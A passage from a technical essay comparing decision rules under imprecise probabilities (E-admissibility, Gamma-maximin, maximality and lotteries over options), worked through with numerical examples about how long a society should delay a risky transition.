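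Levi's 2006 paper has a political case with the same structure. George and Tony must act together in a war. By George's probabilities, staying the course is best and leaving at once is worst. Tony's probabilities reverse that order, and both men rank a phased withdrawal in between. Levi scales each man's expected values so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If phased withdrawal scores below one half for both men, he calls it second worst. No weighted average of their opinions can then make it best, because either staying or leaving at once scores at least one half in any such average.

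On this scale, a 10-year delay in the two-world example scores 0.14 in H and 0.44 in S, so it is second worst. Levi then mistakenly claims that, in a convex credal set, a compromise is prohibited only if it is second worst. A 30-year delay scores 0.84 in S, far above one half, so it is not second worst, but it is still nowhere-optimal because it scores almost zero in H.

The correct test is whether the compromise's two scores add up to at least 1. If they do, the compromise is at least as good as both extremes when the two opinions have equal weight. If they don't, some lottery between the extremes is better than the compromise under both opinions. The scores for the 10-year delay add up to 0.57, and it gives a 12 percent chance of coming through in H and a 51 percent chance in S. A coin toss between going at once and waiting 74 years gives 45 and 56 percent. The scores for the 30-year delay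 add up to 0.84, and it gives a 0.2 percent chance in H and an 80 percent chance in S. A lottery between the same extremes, with a one in ten chance of going at once, gives 9 and 84 percent.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that this holds generally for convex credal sets that include their boundaries. For any nowhere-optimal option, there is a lottery over the E-admissible options that has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Troffaes adds that no lottery can do this to an E-admissible option. Under the distribution that makes the option best, a lottery over its rivals is worth an average of their values, and none of them is worth more than the option itself. (Theorists disagree about whether a compromise is really forbidden when nobody is offering such a lottery.)

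### When the range is unbroken

If λ is known and the credal set is convex, the permitted range has no gaps, however uncertain the agent is about α and r₀. The slope of the value curve shows why. For given values of the three quantities, it is

exp(−λT) × [r₀(λ + α) exp(−αT) − λ]

When λ is known, the factor outside the brackets is the same for every curve, so averaging the curves only averages what is inside the brackets. The bracketed quantity falls as T grows, for every α and r₀, and so does its average. The slope of an averaged curve can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, so the averaged curve also has a single peak.

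Suppose the best delay is 10 years under one distribution in the credal set and 30 years under another. At 20 years, the first value curve is falling and the second is rising, so some weighted average of them is flat there. If the averaged curve has a single peak, it is flat only at the top, so 20 years is the best delay for that average. The credal set is convex, so it contains that average, which makes 20 years E-admissible. The same argument works for any delay between two permissible ones.

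Both conditions matter. Without convexity, the range of permissible delays can have a gap even when λ is known, as in the earlier case where only delays of 9 and 72 years were best.

In the two-world example the credal set is convex, but λ differs between the worlds, so the averaged curve can have two peaks. At a weight of about 0.49 on H, the averaged curve is flat at 10 years because it has a local minimum there. The chance of getting through the transition safely is 32 percent with that delay, compared with 54 percent for going at once and 46 percent for waiting 74 years. In general, a convex credal set produces a gap in the permissible delays only if two separate delays tie for best under some distribution in the set. As the weights change gradually, the best delay can jump only at such a tie.

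Uncertainty about λ doesn't always produce a gap. Suppose the hazard in H is lower than 0.2 and everything else stays the same.

| Yearly hazard in H | Permissible delays |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | everything from 0 to 74 years |
| 0.06 | 0, and 52 to 74 years |
| 0.1 | 0, and 73 to 74 years |
| 0.2 | 0, and 74 years |

The gap in the range of permissible delays opens when the hazard passes about 0.052, just above the rate of safety progress in S. Below that level, the losses in H fade more slowly than the gains in S, so waiting becomes less worthwhile over time and stopping can make sense at any point. Above it, delays in the middle of the range quickly become impermissible as the hazard rises. An increase from 0.05 to 0.06, which no one could detect in advance, rules out a 50-year range of delays.

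This is less alarming than it looks, because E-admissibility ignores margins. When the hazard in H is 0.06, a 12-year delay is nowhere-optimal, but at the weight most favourable to it, its chance of success is only one percentage point below that of the best delay. When the hazard is 0.2, a 10-year delay falls short by 17 points even at its most favourable weight. Troffaes gives an example with a similarly thin margin, in which an agent chooses among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. One bet pays 2.35 for certain and is nowhere-optimal, although the best bets are worth only 2.40 when the chance of heads is 40 percent. An agent unsure of its inputs has good reason to check how far a delay falls short before dismissing it.

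### Testing a list of dates

When several quantities are uncertain, an agent can't calculate the permitted range from a formula, but it can test a finite set of delays by linear programming, a standard method for problems in which every condition is a linear equation or inequality.

The agent first lists the combinations of λ, α and r₀ that it considers possible. It then calculates the chance of coming through for each delay on the menu under each combination. Write v(i, j) for the chance with delay i under combination j. To test delay i, a computer searches for probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, one for each combination, that satisfy three conditions:

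- none of them is negative, and they add up to 1;
- they respect every limit that defines the credal set, such as "the probability that α is below 0.1 is at most 0.7";
- for every rival delay k, the sum of πⱼ × (v(i, j) − v(k, j)) over all the combinations is at least zero.

If such probabilities exist, they form a distribution in the credal set under which delay i is best, so delay i is E-admissible. If they don't exist, delay i is nowhere-optimal. Utkin and Augustin (2005) published a version of this test in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*. In *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) trace the idea to earlier work by Kyburg and Pittarelli. The agent needs to solve only one program for each delay, so a menu of every month in the next century takes 1,200 programs.

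In the two-world example, the only unknown probability is w. When the menu is 0, 10 and 74 years, the 10-year delay is at least as good as going at once if w is no more than 0.285, and at least as good as waiting 74 years if w is no less than 0.767. No w satisfies both conditions, so the program has no solution and the 10-year delay is not E-admissible. The 74-year delay is at least as good as going at once if w is no more than 0.441, and at least as good as waiting 10 years if w is no more than 0.767. Any w up to 0.441 satisfies both conditions.

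As in Levi's bet, whether an option is E-admissible depends on which other options are available. If the society needs five years to build the technology, the shortest available delay is five years, and that delay becomes E-admissible although it was nowhere-optimal when shorter delays were available. The permissible delays are then 5 and 74 years. An agent should therefore apply the test only to the dates available to it.

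Before running the linear programs, the agent can shorten the menu with a check that takes less computation. *Interval dominance*, which *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) recommends for long menus, removes any option whose highest expected value across the credal set is below the lowest expected value of some other option. In the progress example, going at once gives an 80 percent chance of success at every rate of progress. A wait of more than 112 years cannot reach 80 percent even if the transition becomes perfectly safe, so the agent can rule out all such delays. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests a finer filter, which removes any option that a single other option beats under every distribution. Neither filter removes an E-admissible option, but both can leave options that are optimal under no distribution,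 so the agent still has to run the linear programs on whatever remains.

The list of combinations needs as much care as the menu. If the agent in the progress example lists only the rates 0.005 and 0.3, the test rejects every delay much longer than 11 years, however many dates are on the menu. Adding 0.02 to the list extends the range to 39.4 years, close to the true limit of 39.8.

Linear programming also requires the constraints on the credal set to be linear. If the agent assumes that λ and α are independent, the constraints contain products of unknown probabilities. Kikuti and colleagues handle such problems with multilinear programs, which are much harder to solve.

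Some agents will find it easier to say which options they would refuse than to state limits on probabilities. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, start from such refusals, keep every distribution compatible with them, and use those distributions to test the options on a new menu. Suppose an agent in the two-world example would refuse to go at once if its only alternative were to wait 10 years. That refusal rules out every w of 0.285 or more. The remaining weights are all below 0.441, so the only permissible delay on the full menu is 74 years.

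## Gamma-maximin: usually one delay, chosen by the worst case

E-admissibility left one society with a 40-year range of dates and another with two dates 74 years apart. Gamma-maximin usually leaves a single date. An agent that follows it finds the lowest expected value that each option has anywhere in the credal set, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. For a credal set P, the worst-case value of a delay T is

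W(T) = the minimum of V_p(T) over all p in P

and the agent chooses the T in D with the highest W(T). Troffaes compares this to a game against nature, in which nature answers each choice with the distribution that hurts the agent most. If the set has only one member, the rule is to maximize expected value.

Under Gamma-maximin, an agent with a range of probabilities normally has only one best delay, because W(T) is a single number for each delay and so ranks them all. Troffaes notes that this is usually true even of a completely ignorant agent, whose credal set contains every distribution. Adding a delay to the menu or removing one never reverses the order of two others, as it can under E-admissibility. The agent also doesn't need to settle whether credal sets must be convex. A weighted average of two distributions gives a delay a value between the values those two give it, so adding averages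 to the set doesn't change the lowest value.

### The slowest rate decides

In the progress example, faster progress improves the chance of coming through the transition for every delay above zero. The worst distribution therefore puts all its probability on the slowest rate the society hasn't ruled out, and the society acts as if it were certain of that rate. If the slowest rate is α = 0.005, the society starts the transition at once, with an 80 percent chance of coming through. Waiting 10 years would make the chance 79.4 percent at the slowest rate and 97 percent at the fastest, so the society gives up a possible gain of 17 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of 0.6 points.

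If the society can rule out every rate below 0.05, it waits 33 years. It goes at once if the lower limit is 0.008 or less. Above that, the chosen delay rises steeply, to 11 years for a limit of 0.009 and 18 years for 0.01. Carr's complaint that the edges of a credal set are arbitrary is therefore more damaging here than it was for E-admissibility, because a small shift in the lower limit moves the only date that Gamma-maximin permits, whereas it moved only one end of the E-admissible range.

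Learning more can also make a previously impermissible date permissible, which cannot happen under E-admissibility. For example, a society that learns that α is at least 0.05 must wait 33 years instead of making the transition now.

The rule uses the worst expected value, though, not the worst outcome. Take again the society that excludes no rate in the interval but gives rates of 0.1 or more at least a one in four chance. The worst distribution then puts three quarters of its probability on 0.005 and one quarter on 0.1. The best delay under that distribution is 16 years, which gives a worst-case chance of 82.5 percent. So a modest judgment about how likely fast progress is can outweigh a slow rate that the society cannot exclude.

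### When several delays tie

Gamma-maximin permits a range of delays only if they tie for the highest worst-case value. Such a tie would occur if the society in the progress example also couldn't rule out a world where the date makes no difference. In that world there is no background hazard, preparation achieves nothing, and the transition fails one time in four. The chance of coming through is therefore 75 percent at every delay, so no delay can have a worst-case chance above 75 percent. Going at once and every delay up to about 66 years tie at that figure, because each leaves a chance of at least 75 percent even with the slowest progress.

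(Troffaes would first discard any option that some rival never does worse than and sometimes beats. That shortens the range to 39.8 years, since a longer wait is worse than a 39.8-year one at every rate of progress.)

A tiny change to the added world can break the tie and determine the delay, even though the date matters least in that world. If the added world had a background hazard of one in a million a year, the society would have to make the transition at once. If it had no background hazard but preparation cut the transition risk by one part in a million a year, the society would have to wait about 66 years.

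An agent can also get a range of dates by leaving its credal set vague. *A note against the maximality rule* discusses an agent for whom a probability range of 0.45 to 0.65 is as acceptable as one of 0.42 to 0.66, and questions whether this fits the usual account of imprecise probabilities. A society might be similarly unsure where to set the slowest credible rate of progress. If any limit from 0.005 to 0.05 seems acceptable, the corresponding dates range from now to 39.8 years from now. Gamma-maximin still gives one date for each credal set, and the range arises because the society has not settled on a set.

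### A compromise that E-admissibility forbids

In the two-world example, waiting lowers the chance of coming through in H and, for the first 74 years, raises it in S. The credal set includes every w from 0 to 1, so a delay's worst-case chance is its chance in whichever world is worse for it, which is S for short delays and H for long ones. This worst-case chance is highest at about 4.6 years, when the chance is 36 percent in both worlds. It is 20 percent with no delay, 12 percent with a 10-year delay and almost zero with a 74-year delay. Gamma-maximin therefore requires the society to wait about 4.6 years.

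This delay is not E-admissible. Whatever w is, the 4.6-year delay gives a 36 percent chance, while the better of the two extreme delays gives at least 51 percent. In exchange for knowing its chance, the society gives up at least 15 percentage points under every distribution it considers possible.

It makes this trade, choosing the 4.6-year delay, only if its credal set is wide enough to include some w below 0.23 and some w above 0.60. A society whose weights run from 0.3 to 0.9 goes at once, with a worst-case chance of 41 percent. One whose weights run from 0.1 to 0.5 waits 74 years, with a worst-case chance of 46 percent.

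In *A contrast between two decision rules for use with (convex) sets*, Seidenfeld (2004) illustrates the same conflict with three options. The probability of the first state can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Option | First state | Second state | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the first state | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet on the second state | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sure thing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

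Under Gamma-maximin, the agent must take the sure thing. But at every probability, at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more, so the sure thing is never optimal. E-admissibility therefore forbids it and permits either bet.

### Axioms for the worst case

The best-known defence of the rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). They start from another of Ellsberg's experiments, with two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. The first urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mixture in the second. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because red and black in the second urn would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about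 the second urn to settle on one distribution, so they consider several and value each bet by its lowest expected utility.

They then work out which preferences lead to this rule. Their options, called acts, give the agent a lottery with known odds in each possible state of the world. An equal mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a half chance of what the one act yields there and a half chance of what the other yields. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state. The main axioms are:

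- **Order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
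- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

In the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across some closed, convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, only one such set fits its preferences.

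The set of distributions in this theorem is whatever set fits the agent's preferences, and it need not match the set that the evidence leaves open. A society choosing a date could therefore satisfy every axiom and still use a much smaller set than its evidence allows, perhaps a single distribution.

### Caution as a way to complete a ranking

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) close that gap with a further assumption. They describe an agent by two rankings. The first contains only preferences that the agent could convince others to accept. It ranks f at least as high as g when f has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in the set, and it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Because the agent still has to choose, it also needs a complete ranking, which contains preferences that nobody could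 convince the agent are wrong.

Two conditions, consistency and caution, connect the rankings. Consistency requires the complete ranking to keep every preference that the agent can justify to others. Caution requires the agent to rank a constant act at least as high as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain act is at least as good under every distribution. Given the other axioms, these two conditions hold exactly when the agent completes its ranking by Gamma-maximin, using the same set of distributions as before.

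Caution alone nearly determines the choice of delay in both examples. In the progress example, going at once is a constant act because it gives an 80 percent chance at every rate of progress. The 4.6-year delay in the two-world example is also constant, at 36 percent in both worlds. In each example, no other delay is at least as good as the constant act under every distribution, so an agent that accepts Caution must rank the constant act at the top. Whether a society should wait 4.6 years in the two-world example therefore depends largely on whether it should give known odds this much priority.

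Gilboa and colleagues call Caution a demanding assumption and accept that it makes the rule extreme when the set represents hard evidence. An agent that drops Caution can keep Consistency and apply the worst-case rule to a smaller set inside the original one. If the agent also accepts full independence, the smaller set contains a single distribution. They also say that what counts as hard evidence is subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. In the progress example, the choice of what counts as hard evidence could determine whether the agent goes now or waits 18 years.

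People seem to find some caution attractive on reflection. In a laboratory experiment, *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024) found that clarifying the decision problem moved subjects' choices towards ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg's bets reveal. This is some evidence that the dislike is not just confusion, but it does not show how much expected value it is worth giving up to avoid unknown odds. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that a rational agent should aim for robust choices rather than try to avoid ambiguity, and that what counts as robust depends on the context. On his view, an agent may reasonably violate the usual requirements of consistency across menus, and ambiguity aversion appears only when those requirements are imposed. Gamma-maximin's stable ranking, an apparent advantage, would then no longer count in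 its favour.

### The price of hedging

Expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which extends certainty-independence to mixtures with any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler reject this axiom because it does not account for hedging, in which an agent mixes uncertain acts that offset each other.

The two-world example shows what they reject. Under Gamma-maximin, the society prefers going at once, with a worst case of 20 percent, to waiting 74 years, with a worst case of almost zero. Full independence would then require it to prefer going at once to tossing a coin between the two. But the toss gives at least a 45 percent chance in either world, so the society prefers the toss. A defender can say that the toss makes the result depend much less on which world the society lives in. A critic can answer that the toss will lead either to going at once, which the society could have done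 anyway, or to a wait it likes less.

Hedging can also leave an agent worse off over a series of choices. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives an example with an agent that rules nothing out. The agent first chooses between 1 unit of utility for sure and a bet worth 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. It then chooses between another sure unit and a bet worth 3 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. Judging each choice by its worst case, it takes the sure unit both times and gets 2, although the two bets together would have given it 3 in any weather. Pettigrew does not think this is decisive, because a rule that does badly in one sequence may do well in others. An agent that foresees both choices can also evaluate them together and take both bets.

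Seidenfeld's objection is harder to avoid by planning, because he shows that an agent using Gamma-maximin can put a negative value on free information. Suppose a society with no view about w can choose either 0.4 for sure or a prize of 1 if a fair coin matches its world, with heads for H and tails for S. Before the society sees the coin, the prize is worth 0.5 whatever w is. Once it has seen the coin, the worst-case value of the prize is zero, so it will take the 0.4. It would therefore give up some value to avoid seeing the coin.

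### If lotteries over delays are available

The 4.6-year delay is no longer the gamma-maximin choice if the society can commit itself to a lottery over delays. Suppose the lottery sends it through the transition at once with probability 0.57 and otherwise makes it wait 74 years. Its chance of coming through is then about 51 percent in both H and S. This is far better than the 36 percent from the 4.6-year delay, and no other lottery has a higher worst case. Similarly, in Seidenfeld's example, a coin toss between the two bets gives 0.5 in both states, which beats the sure 0.4.

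The general reason is that, as Schervish and colleagues showed, for any nowhere-optimal option, some lottery does better under every distribution in a closed, convex credal set. (Liu (2013), in *Rationalizability under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, credits the counterpart for games to Pearce.) That lottery also has a higher worst case, so when every lottery is available, an agent using Gamma-maximin never chooses a nowhere-optimal option, and its choice is always E-admissible. In the progress example, lotteries change nothing, because at the slowest rate every wait is worse than going at once.

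Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, questions whether tossing a coin in advance provides this protection. Howard Raiffa had argued in 1961 that someone who dislikes Ellsberg's unknown urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and so have an even chance whatever the urn contains. Saito replies that the person faces the unknown urn again as soon as the coin has landed. The society in the two-world example is in the same position. If the lottery selects a 74-year wait, the society's worst-case chance drops to almost zero, and if it selects going at once, the worst case is 20 percent. In both cases the society would rather ignore the result and wait 4.6 years, so the lottery helps only if the society cannot back out.

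Saito's own model gives weight δ to the worst case calculated before the toss and 1 − δ to the average of the worst cases after it. For the lottery above, the two values are 0.51 and 0.11, so the society prefers the lottery to the 4.6-year delay only if δ is more than about 0.63. Evidence on people's attitudes to randomization is mixed. Saito reports an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which 35 subjects liked randomizing after the state was settled. Of these, 17 were indifferent to randomizing beforehand, while some of the others liked it and some disliked it.

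In the model in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang 2020), how much a lottery helps depends on how nature determines the unknown odds. The agent believes that nature settles part of the matter before the agent moves and the rest afterwards, so randomizing may remove only some of the ambiguity. In the two-world example, the toss doesn't affect whether the society lives in H or S, which is a reason to count the lottery's protection in full when deciding whether to hold it, provided the society can bind itself to a 74-year wait.

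## Maximality and the dispute over compromise delays

In the two-world example, Gamma-maximin requires a compromise delay of about 4.6 years, while E-admissibility forbids every compromise between going at once and waiting 74 years. A third rule, maximality, permits both the compromise and the extremes. It rejects an option only if some single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. In symbols, a delay T in D is permissible if

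for every T′ in D there is a p in P such that V_p(T) ≥ V_p(T′).

E-admissibility requires a single p that makes T at least as good as all its rivals, while maximality allows a different p for each rival. Every E-admissible delay is therefore maximal, and the two rules can disagree only when there are three or more options. The statistician Peter Walley advocated maximality, and *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces it to a 1962 paper by Robert Aumann.

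In the two-world example, the shorter of any two delays between 0 and 74 years is better in H and the longer is better in S, so neither beats the other at every weight from 0 to 1. Delays beyond 74 years are worse than a 74-year wait in both worlds. Maximality therefore permits every delay from 0 to about 74 years.

In the progress example, the rules agree because a wait of 39.8 years beats every longer wait at every rate of progress, and each shorter delay is best at some rate. They also agree whenever the agent knows λ and has a convex credal set that includes its boundaries, because the E-admissible range then has no gaps and every delay outside it loses to one of its end points. So the choice between the rules matters when the E-admissible range has a gap, as it does in the two-world example.

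### How much of the middle survives

All the compromises survive only because the credal set includes near-certainty about which world the society lives in. The table shows what happens when the range for w, the probability of H, is narrowed and everything else stays the same.

| Range for w | Permissible under maximality | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | everything from 0 to 74 years | 0 and 74 years |
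| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 17 years, and 74 years | 0 and 74 years |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0, 12 to 17 years, and 74 years | 0 and 74 years |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 and 74 years | 0 and 74 years |

A 40-year delay shows why the longer compromises are ruled out first. In S, it gives an 86 percent chance of coming through, against 91 percent for a 74-year wait. In H, its chance is 3 in 10,000, and the 74-year wait has practically none. The 40-year delay therefore beats the 74-year wait only if w is above 0.994. But a society so confident that waiting is deadly should make the transition at once, which would raise its chance by almost 90 percentage points. Maximality does not take this into account because it compares the 40-year delay with one rival at a time.

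In the third row, oddly, a 15-year delay is permissible but a 5-year delay is not. Going at once beats the 5-year delay at every weight from 0.3 to 0.9. The 15-year delay is better than going at once when w is 0.3 and better than waiting 74 years when w is 0.9, so neither alternative beats it at every weight in that range.

Pairwise comparison also takes more computing. By Troffaes's count, maximality requires a calculation for every ordered pair of options. A menu of 1,200 months therefore requires about 1.4 million small linear programs, compared with 1,200 larger ones for E-admissibility.

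### Bradley's case for maximality

In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Seamus Bradley (2015) defends maximality as the part of a decision rule that is hardest to deny. Under maximality, an agent should not choose an option if every member of the credal committee prefers the same alternative to it. Bradley finds that every stricter rule he examines violates some other plausible principle.

E-admissibility violates Union Consistency, the principle behind the economists' objection to Levi's rule. A diner willing to choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to choose steak when all three are on the menu. In the two-world example, a 10-year delay is E-admissible against either extreme alone but not against both together.

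Levi answers, as he does about his bets, that the two pairwise verdicts depend on different probabilities. Bradley himself rejects a related consistency principle because it makes sense only when the agent measures all options on a single scale. His example is a fast racing car that beats a more manoeuvrable car in a two-car race but loses to it when other cars are on the track. If the fast car would also beat each of the other cars one-on-one, the example seems to count against Union Consistency too.

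Bradley admits that maximality is too permissive. Suppose nobody knows the bias of a coin. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads, and a penny otherwise. The second bet is better only if the coin is almost certain to land the same way every time, but maximality permits it. E-admissibility also permits it, so switching to that rule would not help. Bradley concludes that maximality gives a necessary condition for a reasonable choice, which rules out some options without endorsing the rest.

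Bradley also considers a requirement he calls Mixing, under which an option that is unacceptable when lotteries over the menu are available should also be unacceptable without them. He sees no reason to accept this, since the agent is choosing from the smaller menu. The strongest argument against compromise delays depends on lotteries, so much of the dispute is about whether he is right.

### Thornley's argument

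Elliott Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, argues that it is wrong to choose a nowhere-optimal option. As Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026), the essay won first prize in a competition that drew 76 entries. The competition asked for critiques of an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni, who holds that our ideas about the consequences of our actions are too vague to justify preferring any action on impartial grounds. (Magnus Vinding shared second prize for an essay that objects to maximality's sensitivity to outlying distributions and proposes graded preferences instead.)

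Thornley imagines a proposition X about which an agent is so unsure that its credal set includes probabilities below 0.01 and above 0.99. The agent has three options:

- 100-If-True saves 100 lives if X is true and none otherwise.
- 100-If-False saves 100 lives if X is false and none otherwise.
- 1-For-Sure saves one life.

Whatever the probability of X, at least one of the two bets saves 50 or more lives in expectation, so 1-For-Sure is nowhere-optimal. But neither bet beats it under every distribution. For example, if the probability of X is below 0.01, 100-If-True saves less than one life in expectation. Maximality therefore permits the agent to choose 1-For-Sure. Thornley thinks this is already implausible, because choosing 1-For-Sure seems wrong if only the consequences matter.

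He has a further argument for readers who do not share this intuition. DiGiovanni holds that a preference for A over B needs some basis for "expecting" that ideal reflection on the present evidence would rate A higher. Thornley proposes three principles about such expectations:

- *Dissent.* If B has a higher expected value than A under some distribution in the credal set, the agent cannot expect ideal reflection to favour A over B.
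- *Unanimity.* If A has a higher expected value than B under every distribution in the set, the agent can expect ideal reflection to favour A over B.
- *Justification.* If the agent can expect this, it is justified in preferring A to B.

Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin, choosing 100-If-True on heads and 100-If-False on tails. The toss saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, while 1-For-Sure saves only one. By Unanimity, the agent can expect ideal reflection to favour the toss, so by Justification it is justified in preferring the toss. The same reasoning applies to any nowhere-optimal option, because some lottery has a higher expected value than that option under every distribution.

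If an option is uniquely best under some distribution, then every other option is worth less under that distribution, and so is every lottery that includes one of them. Dissent therefore implies that the agent cannot be justified in preferring any of these alternatives. Thornley concludes that choosing an option is permissible if it is uniquely best under some distribution and wrong if it is optimal under none. He does not settle the status of options that tie for best under some distribution but are never uniquely best.

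### Why some lottery always wins

The claim about lotteries comes from game theory. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, showed that if a strategy is not a best response to any belief about the opponent, some lottery over the player's strategies does better whatever the opponent does. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, jokes that Pearce was the last to discover this, implying that others had found it earlier. The statistician Abraham Wald had found a related theorem in the 1940s.

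Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, give a geometric proof that is easy to follow with three delays: 0, 4.6 and 74 years. Each weight w gives a point whose coordinates are how much better going at once and waiting 74 years are than the 4.6-year compromise. If w is 1, going at once is better by 0.54 and waiting 74 years is worse by 0.36, so the point is (0.54, −0.36). If w is 0, the point is (−0.16, 0.55). The other weights give the points on the straight line between these two.

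The compromise could be best at some weight only if both coordinates of the point for that weight were zero or negative, and no point on the line meets that condition. A standard theorem about convex sets then guarantees two nonnegative multipliers that make the weighted sum of the coordinates positive everywhere on the line. When scaled to add up to 1, the multipliers are the probabilities in the winning lottery. Multipliers of 0.565 and 0.435 give a sum of about 0.15 at both ends of the line, and therefore at every point between them.

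The proof needs some conditions on the menu and the credal set. Pearce assumed a finite number of options, but Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extended the result to compact sets, such as a continuous range of delays that includes both end points.

The credal set must be convex. The earlier agent's set contained only two distributions, certainty of slow progress and certainty of fast progress, so only delays of 72 and 9 years were best under some member of it. A 37-year delay is best under neither distribution, yet no lottery beats it under both. A lottery that did would also beat it when slow and fast progress are equally likely, but 37 years is the best delay at those odds.

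### What pairwise comparisons miss

The credal set must also include all of its boundary points, unless the menu is finite and the set includes none of them. Schervish and colleagues use an example that violates this condition to argue against pairwise comparison in general.

| Option | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on the first state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
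| Risky option | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

In the credal set, the first state has a probability of at most one third, and the second state is less than twice as likely as the first. The second can be exactly twice as likely only if the first has a probability above 0.2. The risky option is never best. The sure thing is better than the bet if the first state has a probability of 0.2 or less, and the bet is better if that probability is higher.

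But no lottery over the sure thing and the bet beats the risky option under every distribution. A lottery that gives the bet any chance does worse than the risky option under some distributions that give the first state a probability just below 0.2. The sure thing alone merely ties with the risky option when the second state is exactly twice as likely as the first. So the risky option is maximal even when every lottery is available, although it is best under no distribution in the set.

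If the set also includes the distribution with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, under which all three options tie, the risky option becomes E-admissible, but the same options are maximal as before. Schervish and colleagues conclude that comparing options in pairs cannot always identify the ones that are best under some distribution.

That is correct, but the example depends on whether a single boundary distribution belongs to the set. A society that cannot say whether its upper limit for w should be 0.90 or 0.91 will have no opinion about whether that distribution belongs. The objection that maximality permits a 40-year wait matters more for choosing a delay, and it does not require an unusual boundary. The threat of a sure loss also gives no reason to choose one rule over the other. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under either rule, if an agent accepts a finite number of bets, each of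 which the rule requires it to prefer to not betting, the bets cannot add up to a certain loss.

### A lottery over delays

In the lottery that replaced the compromise under Gamma-maximin, the society goes through the transition at once with probability 0.565 and otherwise waits 74 years.

| Plan | Chance in H | Chance in S |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, before the draw | 51% | 51% |
| After a draw for going at once | 90% | 20% |
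| After a draw for waiting 74 years | almost 0 | 91% |
| 4.6-year delay | 36% | 36% |

If this lottery is available, maximality rejects the 4.6-year delay too, because the lottery beats it at every w. The exact odds matter little, since any probability between 0.40 and 0.77 of going at once gives a better chance than the compromise in both worlds. Thornley grants that an agent may sometimes know that a better lottery exists without being able to find it, but one is easy to find here.

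A lottery's advantage can also be very small. In Troffaes's coin example, a lottery beats the nowhere-optimal bet by only 0.05, whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes suggests that this is perhaps enough reason not to count the bet as optimal.

A compromise delay can be better or worse than a lottery between extremes, depending on the shape of the value curves. In the progress example, a society could toss a fair coin between going at once and waiting 39.8 years, both of which are E-admissible. A 15-year delay is better than this toss at every rate of progress, by 0.4 to 11 percentage points, because it captures most of the benefit of fast progress and loses little if progress is slow.

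### One day earlier or later

Thornley proposed identifying nowhere-optimal actions in practice by comparing an action with slight variants of itself. For example, he thinks reflection on the present evidence could not lead someone to rate a $5 donation above both $4.99 and $5.01, because the donor would need some belief about what exactly $5 achieves. For a delay T, the corresponding question is whether some distribution in the credal set makes T better than both T minus a day and T plus a day.

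In the progress example, a 20-year delay passes. If α is about 0.128, the value curve peaks at 20 years, where the chance of success exceeds the chance a day earlier or later by about one in a billion. The peak is where the benefit of further preparation falls to the level of the background hazard, so nobody has to believe that anything special happens on that day. Every other delay up to 39.8 years passes in the same way, except that going at once only has to be better than waiting a day.

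In the two-world example, a 10-year delay is not E-admissible because it is not the best option at any weight. At a weight of about 0.49, it is a low point of the curve, so slightly shorter and slightly longer delays are both better. At every other weight, one of the two is better. Every delay from one day to about 68 years fails for the same reason.

A 70-year delay passes the test because the test compares it only with neighbouring delays, but it is not optimal for any value of w. When w is about 0.9993, the value curve has a small peak at 70 years. At that weight, the chance of coming through the transition is less than 0.1 percent after a 70-year delay, compared with 90 percent with no delay.

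It can also reject an option that ties for best. A commentator pointed out that an action may tie with its variants without being worse than any of them, and Thornley agreed. If the agent in his example could also save 50 lives for sure, this option would never be better than both bets, but would tie with them when X has a probability of one half. Cheng and Börgers call such an option redundant, because it is worth the same as a lottery over the others under every distribution. Similarly, if a society were certain that there is no background hazard and that preparation achieves nothing, no delay would be better than its neighbours, and all delays would tie for best.

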